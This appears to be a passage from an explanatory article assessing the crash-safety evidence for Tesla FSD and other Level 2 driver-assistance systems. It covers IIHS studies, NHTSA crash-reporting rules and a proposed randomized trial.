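The two groups also differ in their drivers and cars. The FSD group includes only cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's onboard computer, while Tesla describes no such restriction for the manual group. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that owners who pay for FSD may be more mature drivers, or live in richer areas with better roads. He also mentions anecdotal reports of drunk drivers relying on FSD, which would raise its crash rate.

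Takeovers shortly before a crash also affect the figures. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact, so a crash counts as manual if the driver took control eight seconds before. A longer window would catch such cases, but it would also include crashes that had nothing to do with FSD. These cases probably don't explain the whole 49% difference, because to do so, Tesla would have to have wrongly attributed about 350 major collisions to manual driving, nearly as many as the 382 it attributed to FSD.

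Missing data may bias a comparison between Teslas with FSD on and Teslas driven manually less than a comparison with other makes. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data because the car was too badly damaged. Tesla would also miss data from such crashes under manual driving, so the bias largely cancels out unless the worst crashes make up a larger share of the total with FSD on.

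A supervised system could prevent many moderate crashes while adding a few catastrophic ones, such as hitting a stopped car at full speed because nobody was watching. Tesla's figures cannot rule this out, because a major collision can be anything from a minor injury at a junction to a death at 75 mph, and Tesla does not report deaths separately. The matched data are good evidence that airbag crashes are less frequent when FSD is on, but weaker evidence that FSD is the reason.

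### Emergency braking and lane centering

A car with Level 2 automation nearly always has automatic emergency braking too, so it may crash less even if the automation contributes nothing. Cicchino (2024) separated the two effects in *Convenience or safety system?*, a study for IIHS. It covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some with ProPILOT Assist, and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, some with Driving Assistant Plus. Cicchino used police-reported crashes from 17 states and mileage from odometer readings, and controlled for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender.

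The study counted only crashes that the systems might prevent, on the limited-access highways where people mostly use them. For rear-end crashes, the Rogues compared as follows with Rogues that had no front crash prevention:

| Equipment | Rear-end crash rate |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| The same, plus lane centering (ProPILOT Assist) | 62% lower |

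Most of the reduction came with emergency braking. Cars with ProPILOT Assist still had a 26% lower rate than cars with emergency braking alone, a result on the border of statistical significance. But Cicchino found that their rate was 43% lower on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. Since the difference was at least as large where the system was mostly off, it probably has another cause, such as the habits of people who chose to buy the system.

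Lane-departure crashes followed the same pattern. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 25% fewer of these crashes on highways, but also 31% fewer on the slow roads, than Rogues with only lane-departure prevention, which steers briefly when a car drifts. The highway difference was larger in the dark, so better headlights may have contributed. Among the BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference. Cicchino concluded that people should treat partial automation as a convenience until strong evidence shows that it improves safety.

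The study could have missed a moderate benefit, because Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not when drivers used it. If drivers used a system for 40% of their highway miles and it halved their crashes during those miles, their overall highway crash rate would fall by only 20%. The BMW result is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase. Both systems were also early designs that do much less than FSD. A highway-only system is unlikely to have a large effect on total crashes, since the relevant crash types on interstates made up only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021.

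Insurance data show a similar pattern. An early bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which is affiliated with IIHS, found lower losses for cars with ProPILOT Assist, but HLDI warned that crediting lane centering "may be premature". Its 2021 study of the Rogue, which Cicchino summarizes, found 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property with emergency braking and no further reduction with adaptive cruise control or lane centering. For BMWs, the reduction was 13% with emergency braking and 25% when the car also had adaptive cruise control, and lane centering again added no further reduction. The larger reduction may not be due to cruise control, because Cicchino found that BMWs with it also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar.

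Academic and industry studies have also found little evidence of a safety benefit. Cicchino cites a comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk. When Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for its older Autopilot system to account for freeway driving, the gap between Autopilot and manual driving narrowed. The most favorable result is that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. Less hard braking may mean fewer dangerous situations, but it does not show how drivers cope with the failures that remain.

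### What federal crash reports count

The largest public collection of crashes involving Level 2 systems comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. As the order stood in 2024, a company had to report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds and if at least one of these things happened:

- someone died or went to the hospital
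- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing.

A report therefore does not mean that the system caused the crash, or even that it was on at impact.

NHTSA's amendments to the order took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA describes the change as streamlining. Reports of less severe crashes are due monthly, companies no longer file a monthly report when they have no crashes to report, and several companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information. The agency also narrowed some of the reporting criteria, for example by adding a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of driverless cars. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed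 the decision to keep the program but criticized NHTSA for dropping some reports and doing little about underreporting.

The order leads to underreporting because the deadline starts only when a company learns of a crash. Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 reports through December 2025, about 85% of the total, largely because its cars report crashes automatically. Ford filed 35. According to the NTSB, 16 of those came from drivers or their representatives, and the database lists telematics as the source of only two, one of which actually came from the driver. Ford learned of one fatal crash from an online forum. Ranking carmakers by their number of reports would therefore penalize the company with the best crash detection.

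The order does not require companies to report mileage either, so the crash counts cannot be converted into crashes per mile. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, including four fatal ones that the public had not connected to the technology. The number could have risen because the systems became more dangerous or because people drove more miles with them. The senators asked NHTSA to require mileage, road type, operating conditions and crash severity, along with the data behind any public safety claim. NHTSA regards the order as a way to detect defects early rather than to compare companies, and even incomplete reports are useful for detecting defects.

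Outsiders cannot easily check individual crashes. The senators and Koopman both say that Tesla is the only company that routinely withholds details of its crashes from the public database, by claiming they are confidential business information. NHTSA sees the full reports, and its chief counsel can decide whether a confidentiality claim is justified.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla crossed a median and killed a school board member. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but withheld the details. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in the same redacted records. A plain description of how a car left its lane seems unlikely to reveal trade secrets, though other details might.

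### Why Waymo's results do not carry over

The evidence for driverless cars is stronger. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million of its driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Waymo compares its cars with human-driven ones in the same cities, adjusts for the roads and neighborhoods they use, and counts the same kinds of crash for both. It also publishes its methods in peer-reviewed journals, so outsiders can criticize them, but it chooses and supplies the data itself.

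A low crash rate for Waymo does not show that a supervised system is safe, because it measures how well Waymo's cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Nobody aboard can take over just before a crash, and no owner switches the automation off when it rains. The crash rate of Tesla's FSD depends on its software, on whether drivers look up in time to catch its mistakes, and on when they choose to use it.

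Tesla's record with FSD cannot show how safe the cars would be without human supervision, and neither can the crash reports from its monitored robotaxis. If drivers catch 49 out of every 50 failures that would otherwise end in a crash, removing the drivers would make those crashes 50 times as frequent.

### A trial that could settle the question

A carmaker could avoid most of these problems with a randomized trial. It would invite owners to apply for a free year of the system, give it to a random half of the applicants, and count every crash in both groups, whether or not the system was on. Randomization would balance the drivers, cars and roads between the groups. Counting every crash would make the dispute over five or 30 seconds irrelevant, and would include any crashes caused by drivers paying less attention or losing practice.

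The trial would be large but feasible, since Tesla has more than three million cars on US roads. Suppose manual driving produces 0.5 major collisions per million miles, and owners use the system for 40% of their miles and have half as many collisions per mile while it is on. Their group's overall rate would be 0.4. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about 700 million miles, or roughly 60,000 cars driving 12,000 miles each. At the national death rate, each group would have only about eight deaths, too few to compare, so a much larger or longer trial would be needed to tell whether the system saves lives.
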